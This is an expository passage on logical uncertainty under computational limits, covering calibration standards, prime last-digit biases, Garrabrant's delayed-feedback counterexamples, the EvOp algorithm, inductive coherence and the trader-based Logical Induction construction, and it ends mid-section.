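The requirement that no quickly computed quantity predict the error leaves open which quantities a reasoner should try. Kosoy's construction generates sample questions with known answers, runs every program up to a certain length on them for a limited time, and uses the program with the lowest squared loss. With a maximum length of 20 bits, it would use 20⁴ = 160,000 samples, which is enough to make it unlikely that a program has the lowest loss just by luck.

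The method needs answered questions from the same distribution as the ones the reasoner will face. The question about g(x) is hard, but the reasoner can easily generate solved examples by picking its own x and y, working out the answer, and then computing g(x). Nobody knows a similar way to produce far digits of pi together with their positions, so a reasoner can only practise on near digits. Some helpers also reveal their values only after the reasoner has had to state its credence, a problem the next section covers.

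#### Telling real answers from simulated ones

Computer scientists who study prediction have developed the same idea under other names. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) defines two standards relative to a fixed class of tests, each of which picks out a group of statements. Predictions are multiaccurate if they are right on average within each group. They are multicalibrated if they are also calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the group's statements with a credence of 0.7 are true. Suppose a group contains 100 statements, half of them true, and a reasoner gives 0.9 to 50 of them and 0.1 to the rest without any connection to the truth. Its average credence of 0.5 is right, so it can be multiaccurate, but it is not multicalibrated. Kosoy's requirement on errors excludes such predictions too, because S may depend on the credence itself.

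*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) restates these standards as a test of whether anyone can tell real answers from simulated ones. A simulated answer is a coin flip with the reasoner's credence as its bias. In the opening example, the real answer matches the helper 90% of the time. Answers simulated with a credence of 0.5 match it only half the time, so a quick test can tell the two apart. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, simulated answers also match 90% of the time.

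### How far this covers hard helpers

For a single term of X, the requirement gives the right result. Y correlates perfectly with the reasoner's error, but the reasoner cannot compute Y in time, so a credence of 1/3 still meets the requirement.

Whether the requirement detects mistakes about combinations depends on which questions it covers. If it is applied to X and Y separately, it does not detect the mistake about "both are true", because a test that sees one answer at a time can't tell X or Y from the flips of a biased coin. A test that sees both answers can tell the pair from two separate coins, because the coins would disagree on 4/9 of the terms and X and Y never disagree.

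If the requirement also covers "both are true" as a question in its own right, the credence of 1/9 fails even the simplest test, in which A is 1 for every question. The average of f − 1/9 is then 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, when it should be close to 0. A credence of 1/3 passes. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues would also converge to 1/3, provided a quick program can recognise the "both are true" statements, because they form an irreducible pattern with probability 1/3. But the algorithm handles each pattern separately, and its guarantee does not ensure that its credences in X, Y and their combinations are consistent with one another while it is still learning.

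Kosoy proves that optimal predictors are consistent with each other in some ways, up to small errors. For example, the sum of optimal credences in X and Y is an optimal estimate of how many of the two are true. This can't reveal the mistake about X and Y, because the expected number is 2/3 whether they are equal or independent. But once the reasoner has the right credence in "both are true", which is 1/3, it can calculate its credences in the other combinations by adding and subtracting. Its credence in "exactly one is true" is 1/3 + 1/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0.

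Conditional credences also work when the second sequence is hard to compute. Kosoy defines the credence in X given Y as the best estimate of X for questions drawn with the promise that Y is true. The reasoner can't check the promise, but it can still estimate X assuming the promise holds. For the equal sequences, the conditional credence is 1, and multiplying it by the credence of 1/3 in Y gives the correct 1/3 for "both are true". Multiplying the separate credences in X and Y is justified only if X and Y are computationally independent, meaning roughly that learning one answer gives an efficient reasoner no usable information about the other.

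So the repair handles any combination the reasoner thinks to include, but two sequences already have four joint outcomes, and each further sequence doubles that number. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a survey, still lists efficient and meaningful standards of calibration for questions with more than two possible answers as an open problem. A later section covers whether a reasoner can at least test its credences in combinations for coherence.

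### The last digits of consecutive primes

Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and by a theorem, each ending has a limiting frequency of 1/4. In *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016) counted the pairs of last digits of consecutive primes among the first hundred million primes. The table gives their counts and each count's share of its row. If a prime's last digit were unrelated to the last digit of the prime before it, each share would be about 1/4.

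| This prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 (18.5%) | 7,429,438 (29.7%) | 7,504,612 (30.0%) | 5,442,345 (21.8%) |
| 3 | 6,010,982 (24.0%) | 4,442,562 (17.8%) | 7,043,695 (28.2%) | 7,502,896 (30.0%) |
| 7 | 6,373,981 (25.5%) | 6,755,195 (27.0%) | 4,439,355 (17.8%) | 7,431,870 (29.7%) |
| 9 | 7,991,431 (32.0%) | 6,372,941 (25.5%) | 6,012,739 (24.1%) | 4,622,916 (18.5%) |

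If the digits were independent, each count would be about 6.25 million and would typically vary by only a few thousand. Instead, the last digit repeats in 18.1% of the pairs.

Someone who learns the previous prime's last digit but has no time to search for the next prime can use that digit, with little computation, to predict whether the next prime ends in 1. This lowers the average squared loss only from 0.1875 to 0.1852. But someone who kept to a credence of 1/4, and after every prime ending in 9 sold for 25 cents a bet that pays $1 if the next prime ends in 1, would have lost about $1.74 million over this range.

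The size of the gaps between primes partly explains this bias. A later revision of *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) reports the same bias in a separate count up to 2^34, about 17 billion, and notes that the most common gap in this range is 6. A gap of 6 leads from a prime ending in 1 to a prime ending in 7. Repeating the last digit requires a gap that is a multiple of 10, so numbers with each of the other possible last digits come first.

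Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan show that this head start is too small to explain the whole bias, because gaps below 10 become rare faster than the bias fades. Their own explanation starts from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, which predicts how often two numbers a given distance apart are both prime. When they add up these predictions over distances comparable to the average gap, only the total for multiples of 10 has a shortfall that grows with the logarithm of the average gap.

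From this they conjecture that all sixteen pairs have equal shares in the limit. For primes up to x, the frequency with which a given last digit repeats should be

¼ · (1 − 1.5 · log log x / log x − 0.34 / log x),

plus smaller terms, with natural logarithms throughout. The table compares this formula with the average over the four digits in their counts.

| Primes up to | Counted frequency of a repeat | Formula without the smaller terms |
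|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| 10^12 | 19.5% | 20.2% |
| 10^100 | not known | 24.1% |
| 10^1000 | not known | 24.9% |

Nobody has proved that the frequency of a repeat approaches 1/4. Daniel Shiu proved that each digit repeats infinitely often, and James Maynard proved that the repeats make up at least some fixed positive share of all primes. According to *Prime Running Functions* (2020), the conjecture also implies that biases of this kind keep the same sign for all sufficiently large x. If so, a credence somewhat below 1/4 in a repeat remains better than 1/4 over every sufficiently large range, even though the frequency approaches 1/4. Sums of two squares, such as 13 = 4 + 9, also show a bias against repeats, which *Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan bias for consecutive sums of two squares* (2021) reports is unexpectedly large in data up to 10^12.

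Whether this bias counts against a credence of 1/4 depends on the standard. Under von Mises's axioms it doesn't, if the conjecture is right, because the rule "pick every prime that follows a prime ending in 1" selects primes whose share ending in 1 approaches 1/4. For an irreducible pattern, the share must also approach p fast enough, and this rule would fail that test if the definition allowed rules to look at earlier terms, as von Mises's does. The gap between the share and 1/4 shrinks roughly like log log x / log x, while the bound shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of picks. For a 20-bit rule, the gap among the first hundred million primes fits within the bound if c is 10, but by 10^100 c would have to be more than 10^44. In Kosoy's version, the outcome depends on the error allowance. The bias for k-digit primes is proportional to about (log k)/k. That is too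 large under the strict cryptographic meaning of "negligible" (smaller than any fixed power of 1/k) but acceptable under an allowance of 1/√k.

For very large primes, the previous prime's last digit is too hard to compute to help predict the next one. Nobody can compute the last digit of the 10^100th prime or of the prime after it. A credence of 1/4 that each ends in 1 is reasonable, but the credence that both do should not be exactly 1/16, or 6.25%. The formula suggests about 6.0%. Using 4.6%, the approximate share among the first hundred million primes, would be a worse mistake than assuming independence.

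Counts can also mislead about the direction of a difference. The conjecture predicts that, in the long run, a prime ending in 1 is followed by a prime ending in 3 slightly more often than by one ending in 7. In the counts, 7 was ahead from 41,231 until about 5.08 × 10^11, when 3 took what looks like a permanent lead.

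## Why can a good track record teach the wrong probability?

A reasoner can find credences for a hard sequence by collecting many forecasting programs, comparing their guesses with the answers known so far, and following the programs with the best record. This works well when each answer arrives before the next question. But the terms of a hard sequence arrive late, after the programs have answered many other questions, some about the same unknown fact. A wrong credence can then have a better record than the right one, however many answers arrive.

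### Choosing programs by their record

The best-known method of this kind is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Roughly, it starts with every possible program, gives the shorter ones more weight, drops a program when its output disagrees with the data, and predicts with the rest. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses an argument of Putnam's to reject the claim that this is a universal method of prediction. A universal predictor should converge to the right answers on every computable sequence, and it should itself be computable. But given any computable predictor, you can build a sequence by always choosing a next term to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can compute this sequence by running the predictor, and the predictor never does better on it than a coin flip. Solomonoff's predictor does converge on every computable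 sequence, so it can't be computable. A program can approximate it, but a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one.

Even a computable version would be useless for a hard sequence. It would come to favour the program that computes every term correctly, which is too slow to run. In June 2015, Garrabrant's series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* therefore tried a version with a time limit. To predict term N of a sequence E, it does the following:

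1. It computes the first n terms of E, where n is far smaller than N.
2. It draws a random program, which may flip coins. Each extra bit of length makes a program eight times less likely to come up.
3. It runs the program on questions 1 to n, with a time limit R(i) for question i. (The limit also has a random multiplier, which is usually small.) If any guess is wrong, it throws the program away and returns to step 2.
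4. It runs the surviving program on question N and prints its guess.

The printed guess is a 0 or a 1, so the method's credence is the probability that it prints a 1.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation. A program that flips a fair coin for every question gets 20 known terms right about once in a million tries, so the method can't check many terms. If each program gets N² steps on question N and the whole method gets N⁴ steps, the method will have checked at most eight terms when it predicts the millionth.

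Still, the method seemed bound to learn frequencies in the long run. Suppose a quick rule picks out some terms of E that look like flips of a coin with a 1/3 chance of a 1, and a program M guesses 1 on these terms with probability 1/2. Let M′ be the same program, except that it guesses 1 on these terms with probability 1/3. Three typical terms include one 1 and two 0s. M gets all three right with probability 1/8, and M′ with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, which is 1.185 times as high. If M′ is 100 bits longer than M, it starts out 8^100 times less likely to come up, but its better guesses make up for this after about 3,700 of these terms.

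A reader of the series objected that this doesn't rule out a different faulty program taking the lead at every stage. Garrabrant replied that a single program could then pick programs at random, run them, and beat the 1/3 coin, which by assumption no quick program can do. This argument requires the method to penalise length more steeply than the random-picking program does, which is why the penalty per bit is a factor of eight instead of two.

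According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the method passes a weak form of the Benford test, in which the algorithm knows that only the test statements count. Garrabrant had not written up a full proof.

### A new guess that has to agree with an old one

The comparison of M with M′ uses only the terms the rule picks out. But the method keeps a program only if *all* its guesses are right. In July 2015, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gave a sequence for which this difference matters.

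Let f(n) be a hard sequence of 0s and 1s. A program can compute f(n) in 2^n steps, and no program can predict it in less time better than a coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/3. The sequence E is

- E(2k) = f(2k);
- E(2k+1) = f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k),

where XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a program has N² steps for question N, and take k = 3. Then E(7) = f(7) XOR f(1000), and E(1000) = f(1000).

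On question 7, a program can run for only 49 steps. Computing f(7) takes 128 steps and computing f(1000) takes about 10^301, so both bits look like flips of the 1/3 coin. They differ with probability 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, which is the right credence in E(7) = 1.

On question 1,000, a program can run for a million steps. It can now compute f(7) but not f(1000). Knowing f(7) doesn't help predict f(1000), so the conditional frequency of a 1 is the same as the overall frequency, and the right credence that f(1000) is 1 is 1/3.

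But the program has already guessed E(7) and can't change that guess. E(7) and E(1000) are equal if f(7) = 0 and different if f(7) = 1. The program therefore does better to repeat its old guess if f(7) = 0 and reverse it if f(7) = 1, since otherwise it is certain to be wrong on one of the two questions. It guessed 1 on question 7 with probability 4/9, so on question 1,000 it guesses 1 with probability 4/9 if f(7) = 0 and 5/9 if f(7) = 1.

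Let q be the probability that the guess on question 7 is right. If that guess is right, a matching program is certain to be right on question 1,000 too. To show the gain from matching, the table gives the probability that both guesses are right.

| | f(1000) = 1 | f(1000) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Program that guesses 1 with probability 1/3 | q/3 | 2q/3 |
| Program that matches its old guess | q | q |
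| Factor gained by matching | 3 | 1.5 |

The same thing happens for every large k. Three typical pairs of questions include one with f(10^k) = 1 and two with f(10^k) = 0, so over three pairs a matching program becomes 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 times as likely to have survived as a program that guesses 1 with the correct probability of 1/3. After 30 pairs it is about 200 million times as likely. If matching takes 100 extra bits of code, this advantage makes up for the extra length after about 327 pairs. The share of survivors that use 1/3 shrinks towards zero, and the method's credence in E(10^k) = 1 keeps switching between 4/9 and 5/9.

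These errors occur only at powers of ten, so they hardly affect the average penalty over all even-numbered questions. But "pick the powers of ten" is a quick selection rule that a seller could use. If the seller charges 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 when E(10^k) = 1, a reasoner that follows the method buys every such bet. It wins a third of them and loses about 6.7 cents per bet on average.

Learning f(7) should change the credence in E(7) but not the credence in E(1000). If f(7) = 0, the credence that E(7) = 1 should fall from 4/9 to 1/3, and if f(7) = 1, it should rise to 2/3. The method can't make this change because it checks a program against its original guess.

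The series first described the problem with statements from the Benford test, which are true with frequency 0.301. The method gives a credence of 0.301² + 0.699² ≈ 0.579 to the statement that two of them have the same truth value. It has already computed the easier of the two when it reaches the harder one, so it gives the harder one a credence of 0.579 if the easier one was true and 0.421 if it was false, instead of 0.301.

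A reader pointed out a gap in that version. The easier statement is also on the list of questions, so a program has already guessed at it and can use that guess when it answers the question about the pair. Garrabrant fixed this by removing the easier statements from the list. The sequence E avoids the problem in the same way, since f(7) is never a question by itself.

Nobody wrote up a formal proof that the method fails. Garrabrant argued that if programs avoid the error on one set of questions by moving away from 4/9 on the other set, the method is wrong on that other set instead, because those questions also look like flips of a biased coin. He also believed, without a proof, that every method that scores programs by how many answers they get right and samples them by score and length fails in the same way.

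### Many questions with one answer

Scoring each question separately removes the advantage of matching. On question 1,000 alone, a matched guess is right only about half the time, and its average squared penalty is about 0.49, compared with 0.22 for a stated credence of 1/3.

But adding up separate penalties causes trouble when many questions have the same unknown answer. Garrabrant's forum post *second failure of inductive learning with a delay in feedback* describes this problem. Now suppose f(n) looks like a fair coin flip, and question n asks for f(k), where k is the largest square number up to n. Questions 9 to 15 all ask for f(9), and questions 16 to 24 ask for f(16). In general, 2m + 1 questions in a row ask for f(m²), and the right credence for each is 1/2.

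A forecaster called G gives a credence of 1/2 on almost every question. It gives 2/3 only when the square is that of a number in the sequence 3↑ᵐ3, which starts with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The first run of questions where G gives 2/3 has 55 questions. If the answer to all of them is 0, G's total penalty is about 10.7 higher than that of a forecaster who always says 1/2. The next such run has about 15 trillion questions. If the answer to all of those is 1, G's total penalty is then about 2.1 trillion lower than the other forecaster's.

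On average, a credence of 2/3 in a fair coin scores worse than 1/2. But each run is so much longer than all the earlier ones together that one lucky answer outweighs all past mistakes combined. G therefore repeatedly takes the lead, by growing amounts, and a method that follows the lowest total penalty never settles on 1/2.

The post turns this into a standard for credences in mathematical statements, the *Entangled Benford Test*. For each n, an algorithm has 2^n steps to assign a credence to "the first digit of 3↑ᵐ3 is a 1", where m is the square root of n rounded down. It passes if these credences approach log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, as n grows. The questions for n = 9 to 15 are all about 3↑³3, with time limits rising from 512 to 32,768 steps. The algorithm therefore has to pass despite meeting the same unsettled statement many times.

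Garrabrant wrote that every algorithm he and his colleagues had considered failed on this kind of problem, including the one that passes the ordinary Benford test. That algorithm's guarantee covers only irreducible patterns, and repeated answers don't form one. In the fair-coin example, the first 100 million questions have only about 10,000 separate answers, and the later ones count for more. The share of 1s typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.005 points for 100 million independent answers. With the repeated answers, the difference shrinks like one over the fourth root of the number of questions, which is too slow to meet the definition of an irreducible pattern.

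Garrabrant stressed that this was not an impossibility result and suggested where a solution might lie. No forecaster's lead over the constant 1/2 tends to infinity. G's lead reaches ever higher values but keeps collapsing. However, a forecaster that copies G, except that it assigns 1/2 to the first question of each long run, has a lead over G that does tend to infinity. The two differ on only one question per run, so no single answer can outweigh all the earlier ones. A method could look for forecasters that no other forecaster beats in this lasting sense. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* lists the Entangled Benford Test as groundwork for the 2016 paper on unbounded delays.

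### Why total and average penalties fail

In that paper, Garrabrant and colleagues replace the hard sequence with a random one, so that every question has a well-defined right credence. The answer to a question can arrive after an arbitrarily long delay, or never. Forecasters may also decline to answer, so one could answer only questions about far digits of pi and another only questions about which programs halt.

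The main example uses fair coins. The first toss determines the answer to one question, the second to ten questions, the third to a hundred, and so on. Forecasters have to answer every question about a toss before they see how the coin landed, so the best credence in heads is always 0.5. One forecaster, a gambler, always gives heads a credence of 1. The table shows the forecasters' total squared penalties for one possible series of tosses.

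| Coin | Questions about it | Result | Total penalty, always 0.5 | Total penalty, gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | tails | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | 1,000 | heads | 277.75 | 111 |
| 5 | 10,000 | tails | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |
| 6 | 100,000 | heads | 27,777.75 | 10,111 |

The gambler expects twice the penalty of the other forecaster, but is ahead after every coin that lands heads. After each coin, about nine tenths of the questions so far have been about that coin, so the earlier record hardly matters.

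A forecaster's *regret* is its total penalty minus that of the best forecaster in the pool, which is chosen with hindsight. In ordinary online learning, where answers arrive promptly, the usual goal is *consistency*: expected regret divided by the number of questions should go to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this is impossible here if the pool contains both the gambler and an opposite gambler who always gives heads a credence of 0. The argument takes three steps:

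1. Nobody can see a coin before answering, so any forecaster's expected penalty is at least 0.25 per question.
2. When a coin's questions are over, one of the two gamblers was right about all of them. That gambler can have lost points only on earlier coins, which account for less than a tenth of the questions, so its penalty is below 0.1 per question.
3. Every forecaster's expected regret at that moment is therefore at least 0.15 per question, and this is true after every coin.

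Even the forecaster with the right credences has average regret that never approaches zero. This result depends on these assumptions, especially that the groups of questions with a shared answer keep growing in proportion to the number of earlier questions. If each coin determined the answers to only ten questions, the luck would average out and the gamblers would fall behind permanently.

Giving later questions less weight fixes the problem for this sequence, but not for every sequence. If question n has a weight proportional to 1/n, each group in the table counts about equally, and a few lucky coins can no longer decide the total. But if coin k is instead the answer to 10^(10^k) questions, each group has about ten times the total weight of the one before, and the gamblers again lead half the time. One could choose new weights for this sequence too, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that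 tailoring them to each case amounts to building in the right forecaster from the start.

They expect similar trouble with real computations. In a simulation of a large physical system, for instance, the same chaotic component might appear in thousands of places. A forecaster that makes an extreme guess about that component will get thousands of predictions right or wrong together.

### Waiting for each answer before counting the next question

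The gamblers benefit from making many linked predictions before any answer arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, takes away this advantage by comparing forecasters on an *independent* subsequence, in which the answer to each question arrives before the next question counts. It puts the forecasters in a numbered list and compares forecaster i with forecaster j as follows:

1. It finds the first question on which both give a credence and the two credences differ by more than 1/m, where m is a whole number.
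2. It ignores all further questions until the answer to that one arrives.
3. It then takes the next question on which they differ by more than 1/m, and continues in this way.
4. For each question it has taken, it adds i's penalty to a running score, subtracts j's penalty, and subtracts a small handicap. With the squared penalty, the handicap is ε/m² for some fixed ε between 0 and 1.

A low score is good for forecaster i. The algorithm adds i to the score and subtracts j and m, so forecasters far down the list start at a disadvantage. It repeats the comparison for every j and m, takes i's worst score, and copies the credence of the forecaster whose worst score is lowest. The algorithm for the ordinary Benford test also judges each candidate by its worst case.

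In the coin example, exactly one question about each coin counts. Let m be 3 and ε be 1/2, so the handicap is 1/18. Over the six coins in the table, the gambler's penalty is 4 and the constant forecaster's is 1.5. The gambler's running score is 2.5 − 6/18 ≈ 2.2, and it rises by about 0.19 per coin on average. After 100 coins, the chance that the gambler has the lower total penalty is less than one in ten million on the counted questions, compared with one in two on the full totals.

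The guarantee applies if the list contains a forecaster that is optimal on the questions it answers. This means that each of its credences has the lowest possible expected penalty given the available information, and that, with probability 1, the correct answers to all its questions eventually arrive. EvOp's credences on those questions then converge to that forecaster's credences, also with probability 1.

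**An optimal forecaster's worst score stays bounded.** On questions that count one at a time, no rival can expect to do better than an optimal forecaster. A rival can get ahead by luck, but the handicap means it needs a larger lead the later it does so. The chance that a rival ever builds up a given lead falls exponentially with the size of that lead. In the coin example, with m = 3 and ε = 1/2, the chance of a lead of 20 is below 0.2%. The total chance over all rivals is also small, because rivals further down the list need larger leads.

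If a forecaster differs from the optimal one by more than some fixed amount infinitely often, its worst score goes to infinity. Each counted disagreement adds more on average to its score against the optimal forecaster than the handicap subtracts, so that score grows without limit.

Only finitely many forecasters can have a worst score below the optimal forecaster's bound, because a forecaster's score includes its place on the list. Those that keep answering the same questions all converge to the optimal credences. EvOp eventually chooses among them, so it converges too.

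#### How long the wait is

This convergence can be extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues give a bound for a finite list of forecasters that answer every question and never stop disagreeing. Suppose the answer to question n arrives by time g(n), and the next disagreement after time n occurs by time h(n). To reduce the chance of failure to p, the bound requires applying g and then h repeatedly, with the number of repetitions proportional to log(1/p).

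Suppose the forecasters disagree on every question, so that only the delay matters. If the answer to question n arrives at question 10n, the algorithm reaches question 10^20 after twenty rounds. Now suppose the answer takes 2^n steps to compute, as with the sequence f, and the reasoner does one step per question. The first five counted questions are then numbers 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the sixth is number 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues say that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement". If some answers never arrive, as when a program runs forever, g is infinite and there is no bound.

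Later work gives better bounds for delays that are unbounded but leave fewer answers missing. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) describes how a single learner can adjust its learning rate to the delays it observes, with bounds that depend on how many answers are still missing. These bounds help little with the coins, because about 90% of the answers are missing just before each coin lands.

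#### Back to sequences that are not random

The theorem is about random answers, and the digits of pi are not random. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the proof uses only properties that random sequences have with probability 1. The proof therefore also works for Martin-Löf random sequences, but no hard sequence is Martin-Löf random. They need a sequence with every such property that a *quick* program could check. They expected EvOp to work on such sequences but had no satisfactory definition of them.

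EvOp also requires the list to contain an optimal forecaster. If the best one available is good but not optimal, EvOp might not follow it. There is also no reason to expect EvOp's credences to be coherent, because it never compares a statement with its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues addressed both late answers and coherence later in 2016 in *Logical Induction*, where a trader waits for old bets to settle before making new ones.

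## Can one method both learn frequencies and keep related beliefs coherent?

By the spring of 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had split the problem of uncertainty about mathematics into two parts. A good method should learn how often similar statements are true, and it should respect the logical relations among statements before it can prove which are true.

A reasoner that has learned the frequencies gives each of the ten statements "the far digit of pi is a 0" to "the far digit of pi is a 9" a credence of about 0.1. To respect logic, its credences must also add up to 1, because exactly one of the statements is true. For pi, the ten correct frequencies add up to 1, but a method that estimates each one separately won't necessarily keep the sum at 1 while it is learning. The algorithm that passes the ordinary Benford test has this fault, since its credences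 in a statement and its negation need not add up to 1. Credences can also add up to 1 without matching the frequencies, as with 0.91 in "7" and 0.01 in each other digit.

### Inductive coherence

A modest logical requirement is that a method's credence in each statement converges to some value and that these limiting values are coherent. But a method can meet this requirement while giving credence 1 both to "this program outputs 0" and to "this program outputs 1", as long as it corrects itself after running the program. In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, which they first called uniform coherence.

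It applies to a program M that states a credence M_n(A) in every statement A at every stage n. A sequence of statements is *quickly computable* if some program can write out the nth statement in time polynomial in n. The proofs can be as long as they like. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. M_n(0 = 1) tends to 0.
2. If A₁, A₂, … is quickly computable and each statement provably implies the next, then M_n(A_n) converges.
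3. If three sequences A, B and C are quickly computable, and for every n exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is provably true, then M_n(A_n) + M_n(B_n) + M_n(C_n) tends to 1.

The third condition matters most. Suppose a quick program lists theorems whose proofs are extremely long. Let A_n be the nth theorem on the list, and let every B_n and C_n be "0 = 1". Exactly one statement in each triple is true, so the three credences must add up to 1 in the limit. The credences in "0 = 1" approach 0, so M_n(A_n) tends to 1, perhaps long before anyone could prove A_n. Applying the condition repeatedly shows that credences also add up to 1 in the limit for any fixed number of statements of which exactly one is true, including the ten about a digit.

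Inductive coherence also implies coherence in the limit. For any statement A, the sequence A, A, A, … is quickly computable and each entry implies the next, so the credence in A converges by condition 2. Condition 3, applied to constant sequences, ensures that the limiting credences add up correctly.

#### A theory built by lottery

The algorithm that achieves this is a variant of one that Abram Demski published in 2012. It builds a random theory:

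1. Start with the axioms.
2. Toss coins to write a random program, run it, and read its output as a list of statements.
3. If the list is consistent with the theory so far, add it. Otherwise throw it away.
4. Go back to step 2.

The credence in A is the probability that A ends up in the theory. No program can compute this probability exactly, because it would have to recognise every contradiction. At stage n, the computable version draws 2^n programs, runs each for at most 2^n steps, and looks only for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2^n.

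The method almost always accepts a quickly computable list of theorems. Some fixed program prints the list, and a large enough draw of programs will almost certainly include that program early on. Because its statements are all theorems, it can be rejected only if an earlier program's output contradicts them. By a late enough stage, the search for contradictions runs long enough to remove every such earlier program.

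Garrabrant and colleagues changed the test for contradictions so that the theory can't leave out both a statement and its negation. The new test also rejects a set of statements if, for some statement A, short proofs refute the set both with A added and with not-A added. Such a set is already contradictory, but the direct proof may be too long for the search to find.

This helps only if the draw includes both A_n and not-A_n, which it soon does. Suppose a 20-bit program can print A_n after reading n from its random input. Then a random program prints A_n with probability at least 2^-20/n². At n = 40 that is about 6 in ten billion, but the algorithm draws 2^40 programs, so on average at least 655 of them print A_n.

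The paper acknowledges at the end that there is no reason to expect this method to give a far digit of pi a credence of 1/10. The method tests only for consistency, and a wrong claim about a far digit is consistent with everything the program has had time to check. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it was "not yet clear" how to reconcile this approach with their work on frequencies. Averaging the two methods' credences would not reconcile them. If one method gives a claim about a digit 0.1 and the other gives it 0.91, the average is 0.505, which does not match the digit's frequency.

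### Prices, proofs and traders

*Logical Induction*, which appeared later the same year, replaces both demands with a single condition on prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell a share.

A slow process adds proved theorems to a list each day. On day n, the list might contain every statement that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

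**The prices.** On day n the reasoner states a price P_n(A) between 0 and 1 for every statement A.

A trader is a program that produces an order for each day, such as "buy three shares of A and sell two of B". The amounts may depend on prices up to and including that day's. The program must write its order for day n in time polynomial in n.

Garrabrant and colleagues decide whether a trader has beaten the market by valuing its shares in every plausible world. A plausible world assigns true or false to every statement, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every theorem listed so far true. A trader *exploits* the prices if its net worth never falls below some fixed floor in any plausible world, while its highest plausible net worth grows without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

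Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and its proof joins the list on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day spends $49.50 on the first 99 shares, and until the proof appears, it could lose all of that money in some plausible world. Once the proof appears, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and it keeps gaining 50 cents a day, so a logical inductor would not set these prices.

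A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever settles. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. The trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. If the trader can repeat this trade forever, it exploits the market.

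This standard is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. The reasoner's prices fail only if some *efficient* strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount, so a single win by a better-informed bookmaker no longer counts against the reasoner.

### How to set the prices

It seems hard to find prices that no trader can exploit, because there are infinitely many traders and they react to the prices. The construction starts with one trader.

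Suppose a trader's order for a single statement is to buy 3 × (0.6 − price) shares, with negative numbers meaning sales. At a price of 0.2 it buys 1.2 shares, and at 0.8 it sells 0.6. At 0.6 it doesn't trade, so it can't make money that day. For an order that covers many statements, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a given statement, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, so it can't make money.

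A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise every price might leave the trader a possible profit. For example, a trader that bought one share below 50 cents and sold one share at 50 cents or more would trade at every price and could profit from each trade. A continuous version could switch gradually from buying to selling between 49 and 51 cents, so at some price in between it would not trade.

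Because a program can't always find the exact fixed point, on day n it searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which that day's order can gain at most 2^-n dollars in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1.

The remaining step is to combine all the traders into one.

1. List every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, run each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and ignore it if it hasn't produced an order by then. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
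2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and shrink any order that could take it over budget. For example, if a trader with a $5 budget could already be down $3 and its next order could lose another $4, halve the order.
3. Add up all the orders, with a weight of 2^-(k+b) for trader number k with budget b. Trader k starts on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.

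The combined trader can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b × 2^-(k+b) over all k and b. Suppose some trader, say trader 10, exploits the prices and its losses never reach $5. The copy with a $5 budget makes the same trades, and the combined trader receives 1/32,768 of its gains. That fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, and the other traders can reduce it by at most $2, so the combined trader would make unlimited gains too. But each day's prices were chosen to keep its total gains below $1, so no trader can exploit them.

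The program that sets the prices never needs to know which traders are any good.

### How the prices learn a frequency

Let f(n) be the hard sequence from the previous section, which takes 2^n steps to compute and otherwise looks like flips of a coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/3. Let A_n be the statement "f(n) = 1", which is easy to write down even when f(n) is hard to compute.

Suppose the price of A_n on day n is always 25 cents. A trader buys a share, waits until the list of theorems settles it, and then buys a share of the current statement. About a third of its shares pay $1, so it gains about 8.3 cents per share on average. After 120 purchases, it has spent $30 and received about $40.

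The proof that the price must approach 1/3 makes this trader precise. Three details need care.

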